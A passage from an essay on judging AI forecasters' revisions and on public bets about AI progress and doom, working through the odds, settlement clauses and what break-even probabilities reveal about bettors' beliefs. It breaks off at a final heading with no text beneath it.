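Some AI forecasters publish their revisions and give reasons. Matthew Barnett has written a retrospective on his timelines, Ryan Greenblatt has written about how progress in 2025 and 2026 should change timelines, and the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts periodically. Readers can use the reasons to judge whether a forecaster gave a piece of evidence the right weight. But they cannot tell from reasons given after the event whether the forecaster would have moved as far in the other direction if the evidence had pointed the other way.

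Checking a forecaster's updates also requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was, but many forecasters report only a single year, such as the one by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached some level. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of changes in an expected value is suspicious in itself, because the normal size of those changes depends on the forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster's average arrival year goes from 2035 to 2031 and then back to 2034. The squared changes add up to 16 + 9 = 25. If the forecaster's probabilities have a standard deviation of ten years, a Bayesian would expect a total of 100 before the question is settled, so 25 is unremarkable. If the standard deviation is three years, the expected total is only 9, and 25 looks excessive.

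When forecasters publish only a year, readers therefore can't tell an overreaction from a reasonable response. Also, the calculation above applies to the mean year, but many forecasters give the median. It would be simpler for forecasters to publish the probability of the same event by the same date each time, such as transformative AI by 2040, and to keep the event's definition unchanged.

A log of every revision, with its date and reason, would make the test more useful. The equality between movement and uncertainty reduction also holds for yearly snapshots, but these can miss most of the revisions. The forecaster who alternated between 20% and 30% would show no movement if they published only after each return to 20%. Logging also prevents forecasters from forgetting the revisions they later reversed.

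Some steady drift in a forecast is normal. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election if he gets through the campaign without a gaffe. Each week without one raises his chances slightly, so an observer's belief may climb steadily for months before he wins. Similarly, the probability of transformative AI by 2030 should usually fall a little as the deadline approaches without it, unless news of faster progress offsets the lost time. A single series with very little movement is therefore no evidence of a mistake.

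Even with a complete log, it would take a long time to learn much about one forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. A question that starts at 20% contributes 0.16 on average by the time it resolves, so a forecaster would need about 19 of them. The questions would also have to be reasonably independent, and questions about AI timelines seldom are.

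Few AI forecasters have so far published both a planned update and their later belief. Christiano appears to have published only the planned update, and Carlsmith revised his estimate of catastrophe without having said beforehand how he would update. Two of FRI's superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk before the main questions had resolved. By Carlsmith's rule, a Bayesian can have up to a one-in-four chance of quadrupling an estimate, so two such rises in a small group do not show that anyone updated badly.

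FRI could get better cases from its participants by asking for their forecasts just before and just after each question resolves. Yael, the concerned participant in the median pair, stated an update on the METR question that implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If her probability is 40% just before evaluators report the dangerous abilities, it should be about 50% just afterwards, unless earlier news has already revealed part of the answer.

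## How a bet on AI progress is written and settled

Unlike a belief update, a bet needs an opponent, and the two sides have to agree beforehand on everything that could decide who pays. A complete bet has a claim, a deadline, a data source or test for checking the claim, stakes on each side, someone to rule on disputes, and a method of payment. Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money on the olympiad and left some doubt about the deadline. Five people who bet on US economic growth in August 2026 were more thorough.

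### What the odds reveal

Suppose a bettor risks an amount r on an event and gains g if it happens. If they give the event probability p, their expected profit is

p × g − (1 − p) × r

This is zero when

p = r/(r + g)

which is the bet's break-even probability. In the growth bet, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others risk $60,000 to gain $240,000 if growth is very fast. Their break-even probability is 60,000/300,000, or 20%. Their opponents risk $240,000 to gain $60,000, so they break even if there is an 80% chance that growth is slower. Both sides face the same price, and someone who puts the chance of very fast growth at exactly 20% has no reason to join either.

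People who accept these terms to make money reveal only whether their probability is above or below 20%. Someone on MacAskill's side could put the probability at 21% or 90%. Two people at 21% and 19% would take opposite sides even though they almost agree.

Bettors reveal more if they also publish their probabilities, as Remmelt and Marcus, two members of the Effective Altruism Forum, did in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. They defined a crash by revenue thresholds at three prominent AI companies, such as Nvidia earning less than $8.5 billion from data centres in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, mostly because he thought one of the companies might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil.

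Two people can use these probabilities to find a price at which both expect the same profit. Suppose one sells the other a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. At a price of x dollars, a buyer who believes p₁ expects to gain 100p₁ − x, and a seller who believes p₂ expects to gain x − 100p₂. These gains are equal when x is halfway between 100p₁ and 100p₂. For Remmelt and Marcus, that price is $14.50, and each would expect a profit of $10.50. Their risks would still be very unequal, since Remmelt could lose $14.50 and Marcus $85.50.

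A midpoint price gives both people an incentive to misstate their beliefs. If Remmelt claimed that his probability was only 15%, the price would fall to $9.50 and his expected profit on the ticket would rise to $15.50.

The two can remove this temptation with a bet that pays by a proper scoring rule. Each writes down a probability, and whoever has the worse Brier score pays the other $1,000 times the difference between the scores. With honest forecasts of 25% and 4%, Remmelt receives $359.10 if there is a crash and pays $60.90 if there isn't. His break-even probability is 60.90/420, which is again 14.5%. For any forecasts q₁ and q₂, where q₁ is the higher, the payments are the same as in an ordinary bet at the midpoint price with total stakes of $2,000 × (q₁ − q₂).

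The stakes now shrink if either person moves towards the other's forecast. If Remmelt claimed 15%, he would get the better price of 9.5%, but the total stakes would fall from $420 to $220 and his expected profit from $44.10 to $34.10. Both do best by reporting their true probabilities, because the Brier score is proper and neither can affect the other's score.

Nobody can lose more than $1,000 on this bet, whereas losses under the log score would have no limit. The best-known bets on AI progress instead have fixed stakes, so outsiders have to learn the bettors' probabilities some other way.

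### The growth bet of August 2026

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the bettors' summary of their terms, describes a bet that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year, relative to its previous peak, by the end of 2033. MacAskill staked $10,000 on this, and Tom Cohen and the AI researcher Samuel Albanie staked $25,000 each. Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll bet against them, staking $200,000 and $40,000 respectively. Moll proposed the bet on the social network X on 14 August, and the bettors agreed on the terms within two days.

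US real GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, so 15% would be extraordinary. The most extreme of three scenarios that the AI company Anthropic has modelled for 2030 also has 15% growth. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that AI systems in this scenario improve themselves repeatedly and do almost all knowledge work, and that the scenario is not a prediction. Even this growth might not win the bet, because if total GDP grew by 15% and the population by 0.5%, GDP per person would grow by only 14.4%.

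Several clauses prevent a win for the wrong reason, and the first deals with recoveries from recessions. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by almost 18% in that year without any new technology. The bettors therefore compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier. Without the one-year gap, a steadily growing economy would have to grow 15% in three months, because its highest earlier level is always the previous quarter's.

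Under another clause, only humans count as people. Without it, if official statistics began to include AI systems in the population, output per person might fall even as total output grew rapidly, and the side that bet on fast growth would lose even though the boom it predicted had happened.

The bettors also named one data series, published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so that nobody can look for a more favourable measure of growth afterwards. But the BEA publishes three estimates for each quarter and goes on revising them later. A first estimate of 15.1% could become 14.8% within two months. The bettors dealt with this in three ways:

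- The fast-growth side wins as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter.
- If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the third estimate for that quarter decides.
- Once the bet has settled, later revisions do not reopen it.

The fast-growth side can therefore win in any of about 30 quarters, but Moll and Ho can't win until early 2034, when the BEA publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033.

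For payment, the bettors split the wager into three one-on-one bets, each at 4 to 1. MacAskill bets against Moll, and Albanie and Cohen each bet against Ho, who would owe $200,000 after a loss. The stakes rise with consumer prices. The terms call the bet "an honor commitment backed by reputation". Nobody has put money aside, so the winner of each bet depends on one person to pay.

The clause on disputes is the weakest. A neutral arbiter is to settle them, for example if the BEA abandons the series, but the bettors have not yet chosen one. By the time they need an arbiter, each side will know which candidates are likely to favour it. The bet also stands if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down. Moll and Ho would win in that case, even if AI could have produced explosive growth.

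The bet also relies on GDP as its measure. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell argues that GDP works well for comparing countries, or the same country in different decades, but is a poor guide to which of two possible technological futures is more prosperous. He says that a person who could learn which future had come about by 2046 should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. If he is right, MacAskill's side could be correct that AI will transform the economy and still lose. MacAskill's side would also win if something other than AI caused the fast growth, because the bet's short title mentions AI but its resolution criterion does not.

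The economist Alex Tabarrok is known for saying that "a bet is a tax on bullshit". In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he writes that neither side of the bet is bluffing and that he would side with Moll.

In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes two similar bets from 2023. In both, the researcher Matthew Barnett wins if real gross world product exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. He staked $500 against Caplan's $2,000 and $1,000 against Ted Sanders's $4,000, so his break-even probability is 20% in each. Barnett also wins the bet with Sanders if the world's energy consumption jumps by 30%, so he could win even if GDP didn't reflect the change.

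Caplan argues that resource, distribution and above all political bottlenecks will hold AI back. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when it can take a decade to collect building permits. But he would lose the bet at 30% growth, which an argument against doubling does less to rule out.

### A bet against short timelines

The growth bet uses one economic statistic. Barnett had earlier tried to measure AI progress more directly, with a list of milestones. In April 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu wrote *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a post claiming a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by a deadline.

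Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and odds of 3 to 1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030. The user Tomás B. took the first bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 to gain $500. To break even on average, he needed at least a 75% chance that AI would reach two milestones by 2030, while Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance that it would not.

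Some readers thought these offers did not contradict the post, because someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance need not give anything a 75% chance. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. Other readers took the offer as a sign that Barnett himself had short timelines. He answered that he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy.

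Barnett also said he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet. He had taken it because the odds made it profitable on average. Later in 2022, after a breakthrough on one of the benchmarks, he put his chances of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These are the break-even probabilities, so by then he expected no profit on average from either bet.

In a later retrospective, Barnett went through the milestones and found fault with nearly all of them.

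| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | Guessing gives 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run with over 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion | Training compute was doubling every six months, and 3.5 more years of this would be enough |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed no sophisticated intuition |
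| Over 80% on the competition-level programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad, by Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed | He still thought this was a good prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving system making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | He had aimed at human level, but most people drive much further than this in a lifetime |

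Barnett misjudged the MATH dataset because he had relied on descriptions of it as very difficult, including by its creators, and on the best published score, which was only 6.9%. After the breakthrough, he downloaded the problems and found that many were simple calculations. The low score had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and by then outdated language model. He might have discovered both facts by spending two hours with the dataset before the bet.

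One reader disputed Barnett's revised view that the milestones were easy, pointing out that untrained people score only about 35% on MMLU and that GPT-3 had reached about 45%, so 80% was a demanding target in 2022. Barnett had more reason to complain about APPS, where a high score could mislead people about what a system can do.

The list was also riskier for Barnett and Besiroglu than each milestone looked on its own. Suppose the seven milestones were independent and each had a 25% chance of being reached by 2026. The chance of none being reached would be 0.75⁷, or 13%, and the chance of exactly one would be 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶, or 31%. They would then have only a 44% chance of winning a bet at even odds, although they thought every milestone was unlikely. In reality, general progress in AI makes several milestones more likely at once. This would improve their chances in the example, because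 the successes would tend to occur together in the same few scenarios.

They chose benchmarks to keep the test neutral between views of takeoff. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI may have almost no economic effect until it is extremely powerful, but they still expect it to do well on benchmarks before then. Using benchmarks made the bet acceptable to more people, but it tied the result less closely to what Barnett cared about, which was AI transforming the world. Dishwashing and driving had the opposite problem because, as one reader objected, an AI might take over every country without being able to do either.

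### Conceding before the deadline

Barnett conceded both bets in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. Barnett thought he would very probably lose and that a win would come from a technicality, and he preferred to settle without delay. He did not claim that AI had already reached two milestones.

A concession like this is stronger evidence of a bettor's belief than the original acceptance was. Waiting might still bring a win, so someone who wants only money has no reason to concede. A bettor who pays early must think the chance of winning is small, or value a reputation for admitting mistakes more than that chance. But outsiders can't infer from the concession whether the event has happened. Besiroglu, who held the same side of the same bets, waited nine months longer. One of the winners accepted the payment but reserved the option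 to reverse it if the future turned out better than expected.

A reader argued that because Barnett had lost so early, he should now accept the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. If AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. This date was still later because he thought regulation, war and other obstacles could cause long delays.

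Barnett's position is coherent if the milestones were easy. AI would then be likely to reach them on both short and long timelines, so reaching them has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Missing them would have been much stronger evidence against short timelines than reaching them was in favor, because a miss would have greatly surprised anyone who expected AGI within a few years. But Barnett judged the milestones easy only after he began to expect a loss, and he had not written down likelihoods beforehand to show how far the result should move him.

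By the 2026 deadline, AI had certainly reached one of the seven milestones, the olympiad gold medal in July 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as a hit. Barnett and Besiroglu would still have won if that were the only one. But AI had very probably reached a second, because AI developers had reported scores above 90% on MATH by the end of 2024, in some cases on only a sample of the problems. In February 2025, before the gold medal, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning.

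Both men had already conceded, so nobody had to formally rule on the remaining milestones, though some would have needed a ruling. For example, GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, but the bet required more than 80% on each of the benchmark's 57 tasks.

Another person who offered to take the 2030 bet wanted to void it if the major AI laboratories deliberately slowed down. When someone asked whether OpenAI had already done so by spending months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, the person who had proposed the condition was not sure. Such a condition can protect a bettor from losing for an irrelevant reason, but it also gives the two sides something else to disagree about.

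### Bets that need judges

A bet on a benchmark or an economic statistic can be settled mechanically, but many claims about AI are about the quality of its work. In December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (not the Marcus of the market-crash bet) and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on ten tasks that have to be judged on quality. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

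Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Others, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases, require an expert. The hardest include writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so AI must complete at least one of these three for him to win.

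The two men will together choose a panel of judges, who will have broad discretion. The judges will decide whether a task is technically feasible with modest resources, defined in the terms as about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has built a system for it. This prevents Marcus from winning merely because nobody expected a task to be profitable, but it means the judges may have to rule on something that has not been tried.

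If Brundage loses, he donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Brundage therefore breaks even with a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) and Marcus with a 9% chance, though the terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides who chooses the charities. The odds are still 10 to 1 if each man would otherwise have given the same sum to a charity of his own choice.

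The bet is open until the end of 2027. In January 2025, soon after it was announced, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, far below the 91% he needed to break even. That forecast is too old to show who is ahead now.

The blogger Scott Alexander's bet on image generators shows what can go wrong when a bettor judges his own success. In June 2022 he bet a reader that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five elaborate scenes, such as a woman with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth. Three months later he announced that he had won. Readers objected that the pictures got details wrong, professional data labellers agreed with them, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he again said he had won, this time with pictures from a newer OpenAI model that got the details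 right.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wrote much more elaborate rules for their bet on the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for human in a typed conversation. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029. Alan Turing left many details open when he described the test in 1950, including how long the conversation should last and how expert the judges should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains how the two men settled these details.

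Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each candidate. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Without the ranking requirement, a computer could pass because lenient judges called every candidate human. The rules also exclude people with brain implants or other enhancements, since otherwise the standard for "human" might rise along with the technology.

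A committee of three runs the test. Each bettor fills one seat, and those two members choose the third. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses. The growth bet has no such rule for choosing its arbiter. The foundation also replaces either bettor if he is unavailable, which is sensible because the bet lasts 27 years. Each session includes at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

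Strict rules have already prevented a false settlement. In 2014, people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), this was a different test from the one in the bet. Kurzweil stood to gain from the claim, but he was unimpressed by the chatbot and expected a long period of dubious claims. The $20,000 bet is still open, and the money will go to the winner's chosen charity. In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put Kurzweil's chance at 85%. But a computer cannot win until someone organises 24 hours of interviews for each trial. Bets on GDP avoid this problem because the BEA publishes the figures anyway.

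### Why takeoff speed is hard to put in a bet

All these bets are on whether AI will reach some level by a date, but a bet on takeoff has to be on how abruptly progress will come, whatever the date. Under the best-known test, which Christiano proposed in his 2018 essay, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%.

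The test needs no definition of intelligence, but it may not resolve for decades. If growth stays ordinary, neither side wins. If output doubles in four years but never in one, the wording does not make clear whether there was a takeoff. In Yudkowsky's view, AI could also destroy humanity before output doubles once.

It is also unclear how unusual a fast takeoff would be by this definition. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that was not preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled within 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Christiano had meant to set a threshold that economic growth had never crossed. He accepted the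 correction, though he was sceptical of the ancient figures and expected later research to make the jumps look more gradual.

A takeoff that Christiano would call slow could still feel very fast. In one example from the discussion of *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant at 100, the economy develops as follows.

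| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

In the table, annual growth rises from an ordinary rate to 100% in four years. The first one-year doubling starts at the beginning of year 4 and ends at year 5. Output grows by 97.6% over the four years before it starts, just short of doubling, and the first four-year doubling is complete about eight days after the one-year doubling starts. Two people could agree on all these figures and still dispute who had won, because the result depends on when the four-year doubling has to finish. The takeoff is fast if the deadline is the start of the one-year doubling, as in Kokotajlo's version of the test, but slow if the deadline is the end of the one-year doubling.

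Real data would be much less exact. No agency measures world output to within eight days, and economists would have to decide how to value products that did not exist a year earlier. If AI made half of all goods almost free and left the rest expensive, the expensive half would dominate measured output, so a huge technical change might appear as modest growth.

A threshold like the one in the growth bet is easier to use because the economy should cross it sooner. In the example, output completes its first one-year doubling more than two years after growth over the previous twelve months passes 15%, so bettors would have some time to collect their winnings. But an economy heading for a one-year doubling would normally cross 15% whether the takeoff was slow or fast by Christiano's test, so if the fast-growth side wins, Christiano and Yudkowsky could both say they had expected it.

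## When the odds of a bet do not show what the bettors believe

A bet's break-even probability shows what the bettors believe only if they are betting to make money, have no cheaper way to get the same payoff, and value a dollar equally whether they win or lose. A small bet on next week's weather roughly meets these conditions. Bets on AI often don't, because advanced AI could make money much less valuable or leave nobody alive to collect it.

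### Betting as a test of sincerity

Economists argued about what bets reveal before anyone applied the question to AI. In 2012 the public editor of the New York Times criticised Nate Silver, the paper's election forecaster, for offering to bet on his presidential forecast. Tabarrok defended Silver, saying "I am for betting because I am against bullshit" (quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*). He later explained in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that his "tax on bullshit" works in two ways: people who talk nonsense lose more bets, and the prospect of betting makes everyone more careful and precise. Caplan goes further in Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically*, claiming that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about.

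The economist Noah Smith replied that bets need not reveal beliefs. Caplan's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* quotes his main point, that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns. Smith had shown this with two bets on whether inflation would exceed 5%, and the notes *Betting odds* (2015) work through the numbers. Suppose that in the first bet, Smith collects $50 from the economist Brad DeLong if inflation exceeds 5% and pays him $1 if it doesn't. In the second, Smith pays Patrick Chovanec $25 if inflation exceeds 5% and collects $1 from him if it doesn't. Taken separately, the first bet suggests that Smith thinks the chance of high inflation is at least 2%, and the second suggests that he thinks it is at most 3.8%. But together the bets earn him $25 if inflation exceeds 5% and lose him nothing if it doesn't, so he should take both whatever he believes.

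Tabarrok accepted the example but thought it unusual, because most bets create a new asset that nobody can offset elsewhere. His own bet with Caplan on how an expert would answer a question was of this kind. His co-blogger Tyler Cowen doubted that small bets reveal much even when they can't be offset. Cowen saw them as a form of self-expression, like supporting a sports team, and thought people show what they think by how they spend their money and time.

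Tabarrok's defence works less well when people can buy something similar to the bet on the market. In the LessWrong discussion *Should you announce your bets publicly?*, one contributor makes this point about someone who bet that bitcoin would be worth over $1 million within 90 days. Anyone who believed that could have bought bitcoin for about $30,000, so the bettor probably had another motive. Bets on AI also have close substitutes, including shares in AI companies and, for bets on extinction, ordinary loans.

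### Bets on extinction

A pessimist who won an ordinary bet on human extinction would not be alive to collect the winnings. In 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having the optimist pay first. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, and the terms rule out the excuse that these survivors might be in a simulation.

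Acceptance of such a deal seems to show a belief in doom of at least 50%, but this ignores the value of having money early. Suppose a pessimist receives an amount X now and must repay 2X, adjusted for inflation, in five years if the world survives. They put the chance of doom at P and discount later money at a yearly rate r, which might be what they could earn by investing it. They gain if

X > (1 − P) × 2X/(1 + r)⁵

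or, equivalently, if P is greater than 1 − (1 + r)⁵/2.

| Yearly discount rate | Present value of repaying 2X | Chance of doom needed to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00X | over 50% |
| 5% | 1.57X | over 36% |
| 10% | 1.24X | over 19.5% |
| 15% | 0.99X | none |

At a discount rate of 15%, even someone who thinks extinction is impossible should take the money, so an onlooker who does not know the pessimist's discount rate learns little from the odds about what the pessimist believes.

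A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 10% a year does better to borrow than to take the bet, which is in effect a loan at 14.9% a year. After five years, they would owe the bank 1.61X instead of the 2X they would owe on the bet. If the world ends, they repay neither debt. If it survives, the bank loan saves them 0.39X. The bank loan is therefore better whether they put the chance of doom at 1% or at 99%.

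Doubling the money over the 13 years of the Yudkowsky–Caplan bet amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year. Caplan calls the bet primarily one that real interest rates will stay below that level. We can't infer much about either man's view of AI from his accepting it. At a discount rate of 3%, Yudkowsky would expect to gain if he gave doom more than a 27% chance, and at 5.5% he would expect to gain even if he gave it almost no chance. Someone who could otherwise earn 2% a year could expect to profit from taking Caplan's side while giving doom a 35% chance.

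### The bet between Colbourn and Grilo

A larger bet followed in 2024. Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and put the chance of it causing doom at about 90%. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to favour animal welfare charities, put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo describes their agreement in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. These terms imply interest of about 21% a year.

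Grilo reasoned that he could otherwise earn 5% a year on shares, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000. He therefore needed to receive only 60% of the promised €20,000 on average, and he expected to receive 90%. By this calculation, he would have accepted the bet at any combined chance of extinction or default below 40%. His estimate of the extinction risk over the period of the bet is about a million times smaller than this 40% threshold, and nobody could have inferred it from the odds.

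Colbourn put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%. He also expected his investments to more than double by the deadline, which would justify accepting these terms even if extinction were impossible. And he thought money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than double the amount in 2028. That preference reflects his fear of AI, but it would justify the bet at many different probabilities of doom.

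In the comments on Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn had made a bad bet because he could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Stein-Perlman added that extra money now doesn't help people who expect doom unless they would otherwise run out of money before it comes. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency, but the interest would be about 10% and might rise, and there would be some risk to the collateral. He had bet mainly to show how seriously he took the danger, which a bank loan would not have done.

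Anyone who bets against doom also has to trust the pessimist to save enough for the repayment. Another commenter pointed out that a pessimist who is almost sure of doom has little reason to do so. To protect the optimist, the pessimist could set aside the full repayment with a third party, but would then have less to spend before doom than without the bet. A commenter told Colbourn that he would do better to give X to PauseAI directly than to lock up 2X to receive X.

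A written contract partly solves this problem. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed*, the forum user bruce (2025) reports giving $5,000 to PauseAI US. In return, Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, with each payment due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive on that date. The first payment tests Colbourn's reliability 18 months before the second is due. The template may make a promise easier to enforce, though bruce says it is no guarantee.

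Colbourn has since bet against Caplan as well. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he paid Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. A win would double Caplan's money in under four years, compared with nearly 13 in his bet with Yudkowsky. This difference in returns does not measure how the risk changed between 2017 and 2026. Both bets repay twice the amount received, apparently because Colbourn accepted the terms of the first one.

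For sums this small, reputation is probably the larger stake. The pessimist will be publicly wrong if the world survives, and can gain reputation only before the deadline, from the attention the bet attracts. One commenter objected to people making financially poor bets for publicity and presenting them as statements of belief. Colbourn denied that his bet was financially poor, but said he would rather bet against someone who dismissed the danger, because that would send a stronger signal. Such a bet may well be sincere, and Colbourn's stated beliefs fit his actions. But the evidence for his sincerity is his willingness to risk money and embarrassment, and the odds add almost nothing to it.

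### What a dollar is worth to the winner

The winner of a bet on abundance survives but may hardly need the money. In the growth bet of August 2026, MacAskill's side gains $4 for each dollar it risks, so its break-even probability is 20%. Suppose a dollar would be worth half as much to the bettors if growth were very fast, because they would be much richer. The $4 would then be worth as much to them as $2 is today, and the break-even probability would be 1/(1 + 2), or 33%.

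The threshold also moves for their opponents, Moll and Ho, who would have to pay in the world where money matters less. They risk $4 to gain $1, but if they lost, the $4 would be worth only $2 to them. Each could give fast growth a 30% chance and still expect to benefit from betting against it.

How far the break-even probability moves depends on how much richer the bettors would be. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely proportional to their income. If everyone's income rose by the 15% in the bet, a dollar would be worth 87% as much to them, and the break-even probability would be 22%. If the bettors owned many shares in AI companies and became five times as rich, the break-even probability would be 56%. Outsiders would need to see the bettors' investments to know which figure applies.

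Some people also bet to protect themselves against a loss. *Should you announce your bets publicly?* explains that betting against fast growth is like buying insurance, because it pays out if the world stays poorer. People pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, so the odds they accept need not match their beliefs. The same applies to the bet between Remmelt and Marcus on a crash in the AI market. At their midpoint price, a ticket that pays $100 after a crash costs $14.50. A buyer whose savings are in technology shares, or who works for an AI company, might value a dollar twice as much after a crash. For that buyer, the ticket is worth buying at any probability above 7.8%. Nothing suggests that Remmelt was hedging, but without his published probability of 25%, an outsider could not rule it out.

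The loss a bettor hedges against need not be financial. A commenter on *Link bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs* recalls that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes. Winning would be some comfort if they didn't exist and he had wasted years studying them, and if they did exist, he would be too proud of his work to mind losing. An AI safety researcher might bet on slow progress for consolation if they had spent their career on a distant problem, or on fast progress for consolation if the danger arrived sooner than they hoped, so the direction of the bet would not reveal which they expected.

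Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has a bet with Caplan that pays him $5,000 if any of several extreme outcomes has plausibly occurred by the end of 2044. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. If it is good, the money would be worth little to him, and if it is bad, the money might be worth a great deal or nothing. Caplan, who would have to pay, is also the judge, so Karnofsky is relying on Caplan's wish to keep his reputation as an honest bettor.

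To prevent hedging, Tabarrok once suggested that the New York Times bet part of Silver's salary at the odds given by his own model and choose his side at random. Silver could not hedge the bet because he would learn his side only after the election. If the bet were a ticket that paid $1, his expected profit would be zero whatever forecast he gave, but the square of his profit or loss would equal his Brier score. A forecaster who dislikes risk would therefore do best by giving his true forecast. The scheme needs an employer or another third party to run it, and it doesn't help if the payment comes when money has lost its value.

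When bettors give their winnings to charity, their own wealth no longer affects what the bet is worth to them, but the timing of the payout still does. If both bettors would donate, the bet moves money from the loser's preferred cause to the winner's, so the value of winning depends on how much good a donation can do when the bet pays out. Someone who hopes to prevent an AI catastrophe may win only when it is too late for the money to help.

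### What a refusal shows

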